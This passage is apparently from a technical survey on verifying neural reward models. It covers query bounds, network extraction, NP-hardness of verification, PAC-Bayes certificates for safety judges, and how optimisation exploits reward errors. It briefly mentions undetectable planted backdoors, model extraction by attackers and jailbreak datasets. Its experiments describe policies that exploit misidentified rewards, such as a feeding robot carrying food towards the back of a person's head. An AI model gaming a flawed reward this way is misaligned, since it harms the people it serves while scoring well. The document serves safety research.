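Queries miss errors because of the flat part of the ReLU, where a neuron outputs zero whatever its weights are. If a neuron's response always had a slope between μ and L, with μ > 0, every answer would contain some information about the weights, and the bound would be on the order of d(L²/μ²)log(RL/ε). A "leaky" ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small number such as 0.1 instead of replacing them with zero, meets this condition with L²/μ² = 100. But the improvement covers only a single neuron.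 Dong and colleagues note that a few leaky neurons can be combined into an ordinary ReLU, which restores the flat part.

### When the measure is too pessimistic

The eluder dimension is calculated for the worst possible order of questions. The robot from Section 3 has 1,024 possible cut-offs for a warm room. If the highest one is correct, a tester who starts at the lowest temperature and works upwards could be surprised at each of 1,023 temperatures, so the eluder dimension is at least 1,023. However, one well-chosen question is enough to verify this cut-off.

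A non-linear reward is not necessarily hard to test, because some classes that are far from linear also have a small eluder dimension. Li and colleagues give the example of rewards that depend on whether the number of certain yes-or-no features present is even or odd. With d features, the eluder dimension of this class is at most d, although writing these rewards as increasing functions of a weighted sum takes at least 2^(d/2) − 1 new features.

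Li and colleagues also report that bounds based on the eluder dimension can be too loose. Foster and Rakhlin proposed a learner that doesn't use optimism, but Dong and colleagues point out that it relies on the structure of the available actions, such as a limit on their number. A limited number of actions also helps a tester. If a robot can only ever choose among 20 known routes, a tester can ask about all 20, and a hidden region that none of them passes through does no harm. This approach helps much less when the robot can reach any point on a sphere or write any text.

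Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2026), in *Eluder dimension*, narrow the measure instead. They study rewards that pass a weighted sum through an increasing curve, such as the S-shaped logistic curve. The curve's slope is always positive but can be tiny, and they prove that the usual eluder dimension can then grow exponentially with the permitted size of the weights. When they count only functions already close to the best one, the measure falls to the order of d log(1/ε), with the permitted weight size inside the logarithm.

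This repair doesn't extend to ReLU neurons, whose slope is zero on their flat part. It requires the slope to stay above some positive limit, and that limit determines what counts as "close". The lower bound of (R/4ε)^(d/2) also grows as ε shrinks, so looking only at small differences makes the problem worse.

### Robots that settle for a local optimum

The robot may never find the hidden region either. Many learning methods improve behaviour in small steps and stop at a local maximum, where no small change helps. In most states the hidden term is zero and stays zero after a small step, so it does not steer the robot towards θ₂. A robot that starts in a typical state and learns this way will usually end up at the owner's favourite state.

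Dong and colleagues show that learners can reach approximate local maxima without exponentially many steps. Their algorithm, ViOlin, alternates between updating a model of the reward and choosing the action that the model rates highest. The model has to predict the reward's slope and curvature as well as its value. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of steps needed is proportional to 1/ε⁸ and to a measure of the reward class's complexity. It doesn't depend directly on the number of dimensions of the action. The number of steps can still be large, since 1/ε⁸ is a hundred million when ε = 0.1.

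Every local maximum of a neural reward is also a global one if all the weights on the hidden neurons' outputs are negative and the neurons' response is convex and increasing, because the reward is then concave. The hidden bonus has a positive weight, so a reward that contains it doesn't meet this condition.

For a tester, the argument depends on how the robot will search. Brown and colleagues define a rational robot as one that takes actions that are optimal under its reward, and a local maximum may not be optimal. A robot that restarts its search from many places, or that can read θ₂ from its own weights, may find the bonus that a step-by-step search would miss.

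### Very wide networks

Very wide networks are an exception to much of this, because under certain conditions they behave like linear rewards. When such a network trains in small steps, each weight barely moves from its initial value. If w₀ stands for the initial weights and w for the trained ones, the output for an input x stays close to

f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀)·(w − w₀),

where the gradient ∇f(x; w₀) lists how much the output would change with each weight. This list depends on the input and the initial weights but not on the training, so it serves as a fixed set of features. The changes in the weights, w − w₀, are the feature weights. Theorists call this the neural tangent kernel regime.

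The guarantees for linear rewards then apply, with one feature for each weight in the network. A network with a million weights needs at most a million exact reward queries. Because the formula is only approximate, the error bound from the previous section also applies. With a million features, an approximation error of ε can grow to about 1,000ε elsewhere.

Dong and colleagues discuss NeuralUCB, a learning algorithm by Zhou and colleagues that relies on this approximation. If there are finitely many situations and actions, the number of samples it needs is polynomial in the number of each. If the actions are continuous, the number of samples depends on an "effective dimension", which is roughly the number of features that matter. Dong and colleagues conclude that this dimension must be exponential in d for their hard examples.

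The eluder proof uses n neurons, one for each direction in its set. A table of their outputs at the n directions has ε on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else, so no row is a weighted sum of the others. Weighted sums of k fixed features can produce at most k independent rows, so representing all these neurons takes at least n features, or about 9 × 10^34 when d = 100 and ε = 0.1. A wide network with a realistic number of fixed features therefore can't express most of these neurons. The guarantee is sound for networks whose features stay fixed, but it doesn't cover networks whose features change during training.

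### Recovering a network from its answers

Some neural networks can be reconstructed completely from queries, which seems to contradict the count of hidden directions. Security researchers study such reconstruction because an attacker could use it to copy a company's model.

*An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network* (Daniely and Granot, 2021) gives an algorithm that recovers almost any ReLU network with one hidden layer. Along a straight line of inputs, the output of such a network is made of straight pieces, with a kink wherever a neuron switches on or off. If the network computes different linear functions near two points on the line, there is a kink between them, and a binary search can locate it. At the kink, d + 1 queries on each side give the two linear functions that meet there, and their difference gives the neuron's weights and threshold.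 The neuron's sign is still unknown, but a wrong sign only adds a linear term, which the algorithm can correct at the end.

For a network with d₁ neurons and d inputs, the number of queries is on the order of d₁d + d₁ log(1/δ), where δ measures how far the network is from certain degenerate cases. With 50 neurons and 100 inputs, the first term is 5,000.

The algorithm can be this fast because it can query any list of d numbers and gets exact answers, whereas the count of hidden directions allowed only points on the unit sphere. At d = 100, a random unit vector typically has an inner product of about 0.1 in absolute value with θ₂. With a cut-off of 0.5, a line through the centre in that direction reaches the hidden neuron's boundary about 5 units from the centre, outside the sphere.

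A tester who can leave the sphere can check for the hidden term with 200 queries, without searching for kinks. For each of the 100 inputs, the tester sets that input to 6 and then to −6, keeping all the others at 0. Since the squares of θ₂'s 100 components add up to 1, at least one component is 0.1 or more in size. So θ₂·x is 0.6 or more in at least one query, and the hidden term affects the answer. If every answer matches the owner's linear reward, the robot has no hidden term. Reaching the same conclusion on the sphere takes at least 268,000 queries.

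But such inputs may not exist. If the squares of a robot's sensor readings always add up to 1, no reading can be 6. Someone testing a reward model for text can normally submit only text, which may not produce the internal values needed to cross a neuron's boundary.

Diakonikolas and colleagues show how much distant inputs matter. They study a single ReLU neuron with inputs from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and write p for the share of inputs on which the neuron's output isn't zero. With exact answers, two very distant queries in opposite directions can reveal whether the neuron is there. But if even a tiny share of the answers can be wrong, an adversary can replace the answers to all distant queries with zeros, because such inputs almost never occur. The learner then needs close to 1/p queries again. If the learner can only choose from a pool of typical inputs, learning the neuron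 takes about d/p labels, ignoring logarithmic factors, even when every answer is correct. For d = 100 and p = 0.1%, d/p is 100,000.

### Exact answers and finite precision

Recovery also requires answers with enough digits. Daniely and Granot's method excludes degenerate networks like the bump in the hallway. The bump is flat on both sides, so comparing slopes at the ends and the middle doesn't show which half a binary search should continue in. Such networks are mathematically very rare, and changing each weight by a random amount of up to 2^(−d) almost always makes a network recoverable. At d = 100, though, that change is at most about 10^(−30), while ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits. In practice, a tester might be unable to distinguish the recoverable network from the degenerate one.

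Chen and colleagues handle every network with one hidden layer, including degenerate ones, but their algorithm guarantees only that the network it produces has a small average squared error on Gaussian inputs. It looks for kinks along a random line by dividing the line into short intervals and comparing the slopes. If several neurons are too similar to separate, it can replace the whole group with a simpler function. The number of queries is polynomial in the number of inputs, the number of neurons, the size of the weights and thresholds, and 1/ε. It can't depend only on the logarithm of 1/ε, because finding a bump of width δ takes about 1/δ queries.

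Sarangi and colleagues prove that if a network's activation functions are analytic, a strong form of smoothness, then almost any choice of 2q + 1 queries distinguishes every function the network can compute from every other, where q is the number of weights. The result covers activations such as tanh and SiLU, a smooth relative of the ReLU. An analytic function can't be exactly zero throughout one region and positive in another, so a hidden term affects the answers in every region, even if only slightly.

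The hidden term's effect on the reward can be far too small to measure. Suppose the term uses a sharp version of SiLU, z/(1 + e^(−100z)), with z = θ₂·x − 0.5. In a typical state, θ₂·x is close to 0, so the term changes the reward by about 10^(−22), which ordinary computer arithmetic would round away. The theorem also requires more than two million queries for a network with a million weights.

### Deeper networks

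A second hidden layer removes the advantage of querying distant inputs. Suppose a robot has 100 inputs, each between 0 and 1. For each input, three first-layer neurons can produce a bump of height 1 that covers a tenth of the range. A second-layer neuron adds the 100 bumps and subtracts 99, so its output is positive only if every bump is positive. This happens for at most one part in 10^100 of the possible input combinations. Everywhere else the output is exactly zero, even far away, so queries along a line can find the region only if the line passes through it.

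Daniely and Granot's method recovers some networks with two hidden layers, but this example fails two of its requirements. The first layer must have no more neurons than there are inputs, and here it has 300 for 100 inputs. The output of the upper layers must also respond to every change in the first layer's neurons, and here it almost never does.

Computing time is another obstacle. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (2022) shows that, if either of two standard cryptographic assumptions holds, no efficient algorithm can learn all moderately sized ReLU networks above a certain fixed depth. This is true even if the algorithm can query the network at any input and only has to get within a small constant average error. Verifying is easier than learning, but this result means that a verifier can't, in general, rely on reconstructing the network first.

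### What training tends to produce

The hidden terms above are worst cases that theorists built by hand, and networks trained on real data may rarely contain anything like them. Chen and colleagues contrast their networks with ones trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, which Carlini and others had reconstructed in earlier experiments. Simple searches for kinks worked on the MNIST networks, and a refined version needed only a few steps per kink, which suggests that these networks had few of the repeated slopes that defeat a binary search. This is encouraging, but small image classifiers are very different from large reward models.

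Training changes a ReLU neuron's weights only through examples on which the neuron's output isn't zero. If no training example falls in a hidden region, nothing in the data pushes the weights toward creating a bonus there, but the data also can't remove a bonus that is already there, whether it came from the initial weights, an earlier stage of training or someone who put it there deliberately.

Evidence that training doesn't produce very small regions of error would help a tester. If every harmful region covered at least 0.1% of states, 3,000 random queries would have about a 95% chance of hitting any given one. At d = 100, the hidden region is more than 250 times smaller than this 0.1% threshold, even with the generous cut-off of 0.5.

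## Whether reading the network's weights can replace queries

A tester who has a copy of a network's weights may not need to make any queries, because the weights determine the reward of every state. For a linear reward, the tester reads k weights, multiplies them by the matrix Δ and has the answer. The tester can also find the bump in the hallway from the previous section, however narrow it is. The weights of the bump's three neurons reveal that the reward changes slope only at a, a + δ/2 and a + δ, so the tester computes the reward at those points and at both ends of the hallway.

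Working out what a larger network's weights imply can take far too long. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear within each. In a network with d inputs and one hidden layer of n neurons, the number of regions can grow in proportion to n^d (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025, *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*). With 1,000 neurons, the maximum is about 500,000 regions for two inputs and about 7 × 10^139 for a hundred.

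### Two questions about a network

The interval problem asks whether a network N keeps its output within given bounds on a given set of inputs. The tester describes the set A with linear inequalities, such as "the cup is at least half full and the laptop is less than a metre away", and asks whether

l ≤ N(x) ≤ u for every x in A.

The equivalence problem asks whether two networks compute the same function, so that N₁(x) = N₂(x) for every x.

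If the owner's reward is also a network, an interval check can prove alignment. The tester combines the two networks into one that outputs the difference between their rewards, and checks that this difference stays within ±ε(1 − γ)/2 in every state. If it does, a rational robot is ε-value aligned by the result from Section 1. This equivalence check is stricter than alignment requires, because it also rejects robots whose rewards differ harmlessly from the owner's.

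The tester can also check properties that combine several linear conditions on the outputs. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) proves that the tester can build such a property into the network by adding a number of neurons at most proportional to the property's length.

### How neurons encode a logic formula

A single bad input is enough to show that a network breaks its bounds. Deciding whether one exists is called the reachability problem. It belongs to NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". Here the evidence can be a list of which neurons are on. For any given list, the network is linear, so linear programming can find a bad input that fits the list if there is one. But 300 neurons can have up to 2^300 such lists, or about 10^90, which is too many to try one by one.

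A problem in NP is NP-complete if every problem in NP translates efficiently into it, so a fast method for solving it would solve them all. The standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of yes-or-no values satisfies every clause of a formula. A clause might be "dry, or carpeted, or not well lit". In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) translates such formulas into ReLU networks.

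The network has one input z for each variable, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. For the variable "dry", four neurons compute two values:

- 2σ(z − ½) − 2σ(z − 1), which represents "dry". It is 1 if z = 1, and 0 if z is ½ or less.
- 2σ(½ − z) − 2σ(−z), which represents "not dry". It is 1 if z = 0, and 0 if z is ½ or more.

For each clause, the network adds the three relevant values and uses two more neurons to cap the sum at 1. The output is the total of these capped sums over all m clauses. If every input is 0 or 1, the output is the number of satisfied clauses. An input such as z = 0.8 gives "dry" a value of only 0.6. Wurm proves that rounding every input to 0 or 1 never lowers the output, so other inputs can't exceed the maximum reached with 0s and 1s.

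The output can therefore exceed m − 1 only if some choice of values satisfies the whole formula. Encoding a formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses takes only 1,201 neurons.

Adding one neuron can turn this network into a hidden reward. The neuron subtracts m − 1 from the network's output and returns the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The new output reaches 1 somewhere if the formula has a solution and is zero everywhere if it doesn't. If a robot's reward is the owner's reward plus 100 times this output, the robot has a hidden bonus exactly when the formula has a solution. A tester who reads all the weights learns the formula but still has to solve it. The equivalence problem is hard for the same reason, because the new network is equivalent to one that always outputs zero only if the formula has no solution.

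Wurm's classification, dated September 2026, lists reachability as NP-complete and the interval and equivalence problems as co-NP-complete. In a co-NP problem, every "no" answer has evidence that can be checked quickly. For example, one input whose output falls outside the bounds proves that a network breaks them, but no known kind of evidence can always be checked quickly to prove that a network stays within them.

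The difficulty remains for simpler networks. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired flaws in an earlier proof that reachability is NP-complete and showed that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights and biases take only three different values. Froese and colleagues prove that even estimating a network's highest output to within a constant factor is NP-hard.

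A trained reward model is unlikely to encode a difficult formula by accident. But Wurm describes two results that limit how far a tester can rely on this. Soltanalian proved that adding random noise to the weights doesn't make exact verification fast on average, unless fast randomised algorithms exist for every problem in NP. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant a backdoor in a network so that no efficient test can distinguish its weights from those of an honestly trained one.

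### When the weights are uncertain

The weights in the file may differ slightly from the ones the robot uses, because developers often round weights to save memory, stored bits can flip, and analog chips are imprecise. A linear reward can still be verified when these differences are small. Suppose the delivery robot's weights are (−1, −3), each known to within 0.2. The test at the bridge requires 2w₁ − w₂ > 0. In the worst case, the left side is 2 × (−1.2) + 2.8 = 0.4, so the robot still passes.

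Uncertainty about the weights makes the problem harder for networks with more than one layer. Wurm proves this even for neurons that only output a weighted sum of their inputs. Such a network is linear and easy to check if its weights are known. But an input x that passes through two uncertain weights, p and q, contributes pqx to the output, so the tester must handle products of unknowns.

Deciding whether some weights in the allowed ranges lead to a bad output is then complete for a class called ∃ℝ. This class includes deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. It also contains every problem in NP, but nobody knows whether it contains any problems outside NP.

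Knowing the weights more precisely doesn't remove the difficulty, because the result holds even if the allowed ranges shrink as the network grows. The proof needs some weights to appear in two places, as they do in many image networks. Wurm leaves open what happens if each weight appears only once, or if only one weight is uncertain.

### Arbitrary programs and fixed networks

Some researchers go further and argue that verifying alignment is impossible in principle. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that no algorithm can certify the safety of a highly expressive AI system infallibly, completely and in a reasonable time. Part of the argument uses Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about arbitrary computer programs.

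Suppose a verifier could tell, for any robot program, whether the robot will ever step on the rug. Someone could take any program Q and write a robot program that first runs Q, then has the robot step on the rug if and only if Q finishes. The verifier's answer would then reveal whether Q ever finishes, which no algorithm can decide for every program.

The theorem assumes that the robot can run any program, with no limit on time or memory, and that a single verifier must be right about all such robots. A reward network with fixed weights and a fixed number of inputs is much simpler. It has no loops, so it always finishes, and a tester could in principle answer any interval question by trying every on-off pattern of its neurons.

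Melo and colleagues proposed avoiding undecidability by building AI systems that are finite and certain to halt. Gumbau Mezquita replies that, by Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem, no algorithm can decide which logical statements are true in every finite structure. A general guarantee across all possible hardware configurations is therefore still impossible. But Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a property of one fixed finite structure is decidable, although checking it may take too long. Someone testing a finished reward model has only one such structure to check.

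The argument is stronger for systems that rewrite themselves. Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can tell in general whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after its next modification. Similarly, a developer who retrains a reward model must verify a new network each time, though each version is again fixed and finite.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* reports a result by Agarwal that makes the same distinction. Deciding whether a system meets an alignment property on all its inputs is NP-hard for feed-forward networks and undecidable for architectures that can run any program. The essay also cites a proof that checking even simple properties of a simplified kind of transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, is EXPSPACE-complete and therefore provably harder than any problem in NP. This result holds only if there is no practical limit on the length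 of the text. With a limit of 100 tokens, a computer could quickly check any proposed counterexample, so finding one would be a problem in NP.

### What hardness means after October 2026

To estimate how long the hardest cases take, which NP-completeness doesn't determine, theorists often relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. As stated in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026), the hypothesis is that for some constant c > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in time 2^(cn) times a polynomial in the formula's length. Froese and colleagues used it to show that checking a network region by region, which takes on the order of n^d steps for one hidden layer, is essentially the best possible method.

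The exponential time hypothesis is false. In October 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in time 2^(O(n log log n/√(log n))), apart from a polynomial factor (Lance Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, Computational Complexity, 2026). The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, so the running time eventually drops below 2^(cn) for every constant c > 0. Anthropic then released its own refutation.

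Lower bounds that assumed the hypothesis, including the one for checking networks region by region, have therefore lost their support. They may still be true, and the new algorithm doesn't make checking networks faster. Fortnow notes that it gives nothing new for problems such as the travelling salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Translating a neural network's arithmetic probably does too. The algorithm is also far from practical. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that no algorithm of this type helps with general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables.

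Many of the old bounds still hold in a slightly weaker form if the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990 is true. It implies that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^0.99), or with any other fixed power of n below 1 in the exponent. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) show in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that the same bound applies to any problem into which 3-SAT translates efficiently with only a proportional increase in size. Wurm's encoding is such a translation, so if the hypothesis is true, no algorithm can decide reachability for every network of size L in time 2^(L^0.99).

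The NP-completeness results don't depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. They imply that if P ≠ NP, no algorithm can solve these problems for every network in time polynomial in the network's size. Whether P = NP is still open. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that an Anthropic model produced a computer-checked proof of Valiant's conjecture, the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, but proving that conjecture doesn't settle whether P = NP.

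### How verification tools work

A problem that is hard in the worst case can still be easy for a particular network. Wurm describes several kinds of complete verifiers, which always reach a correct answer given enough time, and notes that an annual competition compares them. One kind calculates bounds on the network's output and divides the inputs into smaller sets wherever the bounds are too loose.

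Suppose the hallway is ten metres long and the bump lies between 4 and 4.01 metres. If the tool calculates the range of each neuron separately and combines the ranges, it gets an output range of −11.99 to 11.99. This is correct but too wide to be useful, because the output is always between 0 and 0.005. The tool then divides the hallway at 4 and 4.01 metres. Before 4 metres, all three neurons are off and the output is exactly zero. After 4.01 metres, all three are on, the network is linear, and their contributions cancel. Dividing the remaining centimetre at its midpoint gives the exact height of the bump. Only four of the eight possible on-off patterns occur.

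The amount of computation depends heavily on how many neurons can switch on or off within the set of states being checked. Only a few may switch within a small region around one state, while almost all may switch across the set of all states. Checking many small regions instead doesn't solve the problem if the network has many inputs. With 100 inputs, covering the sphere from the previous section takes at least 268,000 regions, even if each is as large as the hidden region there.

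A tester can also combine weights with queries. Suppose the tester can prove from the weights that the gap between the robot's reward and the owner's changes by at most 2 points per metre. If the tester then queries every 10 centimetres along the hallway and finds no gap, the gap is at most 0.1 points anywhere in the hallway. The largest possible rate of change is called the Lipschitz constant, and Froese and colleagues prove that computing it exactly is NP-hard. An upper bound is easier to find, but a looser bound requires more queries.

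### The missing specification

Even a perfect verifier needs the owner's requirements stated formally. The coffee robot's owner can write down three weights, but the reward a chatbot's owner has in mind may exist only as judgements about which of two answers is better. Nobody knows how to write "a helpful answer" as inequalities on tokens, and even "every state with a rug" is difficult to define if the inputs are camera pixels.

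The owner can still specify some properties without writing down the whole reward, such as that the colour of the rug shouldn't matter. To check this, the tester gives two copies of the network inputs that differ only in colour and determines whether their outputs always agree. This would catch the robot from Section 4 that confused rugs with white surfaces, even if the owner had never seen a red rug. The check works only if colour is a separate input. Wurm points out that trained networks usually fail such exact tests by tiny margins, so the tester should allow a small difference between outputs.

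Another such property is that spilling more coffee should never increase the reward. Wurm proves that checking this kind of property is co-NP-complete, so it is no harder in the worst case than the interval problem. But a reward function could satisfy both properties and still assign the rug −1.

The owner could instead train a second network on human judgements and use it as the specification. A proof of equivalence would then show that the robot's reward matches the second network, including any mistakes that network has learned.

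*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* argues that the difficulty begins before anyone trains a network. People disagree about what an AI system should be aligned with, their behaviour is incomplete evidence of what they want, and their values change, partly because of the AI systems they use. Gabriel and Keeling propose aligning AI with principles that come out of a fair process. The essay calls this more plausible than assuming a single correct set of values, but argues that someone still has to define a fair process. Even if everyone agreed on the principles, a verifier couldn't use them until someone had turned them into conditions on the network's inputs and outputs.

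Formal requirements are much easier to write for narrow tasks, such as keeping an agent to a list of approved actions. For broader aims, people can usually judge individual cases even when they can't state a general rule. A tester can compare those judgements with the reward model's scores, but this again covers only a limited number of examples.

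## What a held-out test certifies and what optimisation does to it

A limited number of examples can still support a precise claim about a neural reward model, as long as the claim is about average error. This is the held-out estimate from Section 1, in which the owner fixes the model and people judge n fresh random pairs. By Hoeffding's inequality, the measured error rate is within ε of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ if

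n ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²).

Here ε is the margin of error. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, n is about 18,400, and halving ε quadruples n. As Section 1 noted, n doesn't depend on the size of the network, because testing a fixed model on random pairs is like tossing a biased coin to estimate its bias.

Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every possible true error rate, so it is loose when errors are rare. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) describes a tighter bound for held-out tests. For the reward model in Section 1, which got 60 of 2,000 pairs wrong, this bound lowers the 95% upper limit on the error rate from 5.7% to about 4%.

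If a model fails none of n trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. For a failure rate of p, the probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So 3,000 trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.1%, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million.

These results assume that the examples are a random sample of the cases the owner cares about, which is rarely true of a public benchmark. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts in six areas, filtered partly by hand. The area on following precise instructions has 160 prompts. Even if these were a random sample of a larger collection, the margin of error on a model's accuracy in that area would be about 11 points either way.

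### Choosing among many models

The calculation also assumes that the owner fixed the model before looking at the test. Suppose a developer has 1,000 reward models that all have a true error rate of 10% and make their mistakes independently. On 500 test pairs the average model makes 50 mistakes, but the luckiest makes only about 30. The developer keeps that one, which has a measured error rate of 6%. If the developer applies the sharper bound as though this had been the only candidate, the bound puts the error rate below 9%, even though the true rate is still 10%.

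The simplest remedy is to test the winner again on fresh pairs. The developer can also keep the original test and use a uniform bound, as in Section 3. For 1,000 models and a margin of one point, this raises the number of pairs needed from 18,400 to about 53,000. That is feasible, but the bound depends on the number of candidates. When a developer adjusts a model after each test result, that number is unknown and much larger.

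Something like this may have happened with the first RewardBench, which developers have used for years. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the old and new benchmarks agreed less well for other developers' models than for models they had trained themselves. This could mean that some developers had tuned their models to the old benchmark.

### Certificates for language-model judges

A held-out test uses labelled examples that a developer might prefer to train on. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") remove this conflict because the same examples can serve for both training and certification. They refine the uniform bound for finite classes, which applies the same penalty, ln|H|, to every candidate. A PAC-Bayes bound can apply a smaller penalty to some candidates than to others, as long as the tester sets the penalties before seeing the data.

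Lamb and colleagues penalise each candidate according to the number of bits needed to write it down. If a candidate with a b-bit description makes no mistakes on n training examples, its true error rate is at most about (b ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n, plus small terms. The bound is higher for a candidate that makes mistakes, but it still depends on b through b/n.

The candidates are judges, language models that classify a prompt and response as safe or unsafe. Each starts from an existing safety classifier with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. The weights of this "backbone" stay frozen and don't depend on the new examples, so they add no bits. Only the adaptor, the small set of trained numbers that adjusts the backbone, adds bits.

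The adaptor can be tiny. One version for an 8-billion-parameter judge has a single two-bit number for each of 32 layers, or 64 bits in all. Storing a separate scale for each layer would add 512 bits, so Lamb and colleagues share one 16-bit scale among all the layers, for a total of 80 bits and a little overhead. Those 80 bits add about 55 to the bound's complexity term, which is negligible with 300,000 examples. LoRA, the usual kind of adaptor, takes at least 800,000 bits. This adds more than 550,000, so with the same examples the bound guarantees only that the error rate is at most 100%.

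The table gives the range over five judges with the compact adaptors, at 95% confidence.

| Dataset | Training examples | Certified limit on error | Measured test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 36.0–39.5% | 14.3–20.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 25.8–30.5% | 13.4–20.2% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 17.8–32.2% | 13.9–28.2% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16.9–22.6% | 16.2–21.3% |

These limits are tight for networks with billions of weights, but the certified judges are not very accurate. Even the best limit in the table allows about one mistake in six. The compact adaptors also do worse than LoRA, by 2.1 to 6.7 points on BeaverTails. An owner with plenty of labelled data may prefer to train the larger LoRA adaptor and test it on held-out data. Lamb and colleagues found that limits from held-out data became tighter than those for the compact adaptors once they set aside about 10% of the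 data on the two small datasets, or 1% on Aegis.

PAC-Bayes certificates need only a small correction for selection. Recording which of 1,000 configurations the developer chose adds at most 10 bits to the bound's complexity term, so the developer can compare them all on the training data and still certify the best one.

The certificate covers prompts and responses from the same source as the training examples. The prompts can be hostile, as in Egida, which consists entirely of attempts to bypass a model's safety training. But the model that writes the responses has to stay the same, along with its settings and the mix of prompts. If a developer trains that model to score higher with the judge, the certificate no longer applies to its responses.

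### Why a small error rate doesn't limit regret

Developers mostly use reward models to search for outputs with high scores, and this search also finds outputs whose scores are too high. In the simplest method, best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N responses and the system keeps the one with the highest score.

Suppose 0.1% of responses are bad but wrongly get the top score, and the reward model is right about all the others. A held-out test will correctly measure an error rate of about 0.1%. But a system that picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 responses will pick a bad one with probability 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. If a good response is worth 1 to the user and a bad one 0, the average loss is 0.63. With 16 responses the loss would be 0.016, and with 10,000 the system would almost always pick a bad one.

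A held-out test can still provide a guarantee if the search is limited. The chance that at least one of N responses wrongly gets the top score is at most N times the chance for a single response. After n clean trials, meaning trials without such an error, the limit is about 3N/n. With 3,000 clean trials and N = 16, the limit is 1.6%. Lowering the limit to 1% for N = 1,000 would take 300,000 clean trials. More generally, if a policy makes no output more than C times as likely as it was in the test, errors become at most C times as common.

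Reinforcement learning can make C enormous. Developers usually try to keep the policy close to its starting point by subtracting a penalty from the reward. The penalty is a coefficient λ times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved. Under the policy that maximises this penalised reward, each output's probability is its starting probability times an amount proportional to e^(r/λ), where r is the output's reward. With λ = 0.05, a value Malik and colleagues used in their training runs, an advantage of 0.5 in reward multiplies an output's odds by e^10, or about 22,000. If the bad 0.1% of outputs have this advantage over all the others, their share grows to 96%. Training normally stops well before this maximum, but the penalty alone doesn't provide a useful limit.

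Many errors do no harm, though. Ranking two bad responses in the wrong order makes no difference as long as the reward model ranks a good response above both. A model could misjudge a fifth of all pairs and still always put the best response first. In theory, the error rate is therefore a poor predictor of how good the resulting policy will be, and researchers have had to find out by experiment.

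### Accurate rewards and failing robots

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) ran an early systematic experiment on three simulated robot tasks. For each task, they trained a neural reward on 52,326 preferences between trajectories, using a known true reward to decide which trajectory was better. They then trained one set of policies on the learned reward and another on the true one.

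| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on held-out pairs | Success after training on learned reward | Success after training on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the failing policy a higher score than the successful one, so the training algorithm did not cause the failures. In the feeding task, for example, the failing policy scored 277 and the successful one scored 124.

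The feeding robot failed for much the same reason as the robot in Section 4 that confused rugs with white surfaces. In nearly all the training trajectories, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so moving it backwards brought it closer. The network learned to reward moving the spoon backwards, and the robot carried the food towards the back of the person's head. The held-out pairs came from the same kinds of trajectories, so they rarely exposed the mistake.

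*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) introduces six small gridworld tasks with traps of this kind. In some, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and settles when it stops. A network trained on agents that walk to the goal and stop there may learn to reward still water, which the agent can get by standing still anywhere. Asking people about the most informative trajectories improved average results on most of the tasks, but with only five runs per task the statistical evidence was fairly weak.

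### What benchmark accuracy predicts

Accuracy is a good guide when the search is mild. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models on best-of-16 sampling, using one language model's responses to questions in areas such as maths, coding and general knowledge. A reward model's score on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the responses it selected. This fits the calculation above, since choosing among 16 responses can make an error at most 16 times as common.

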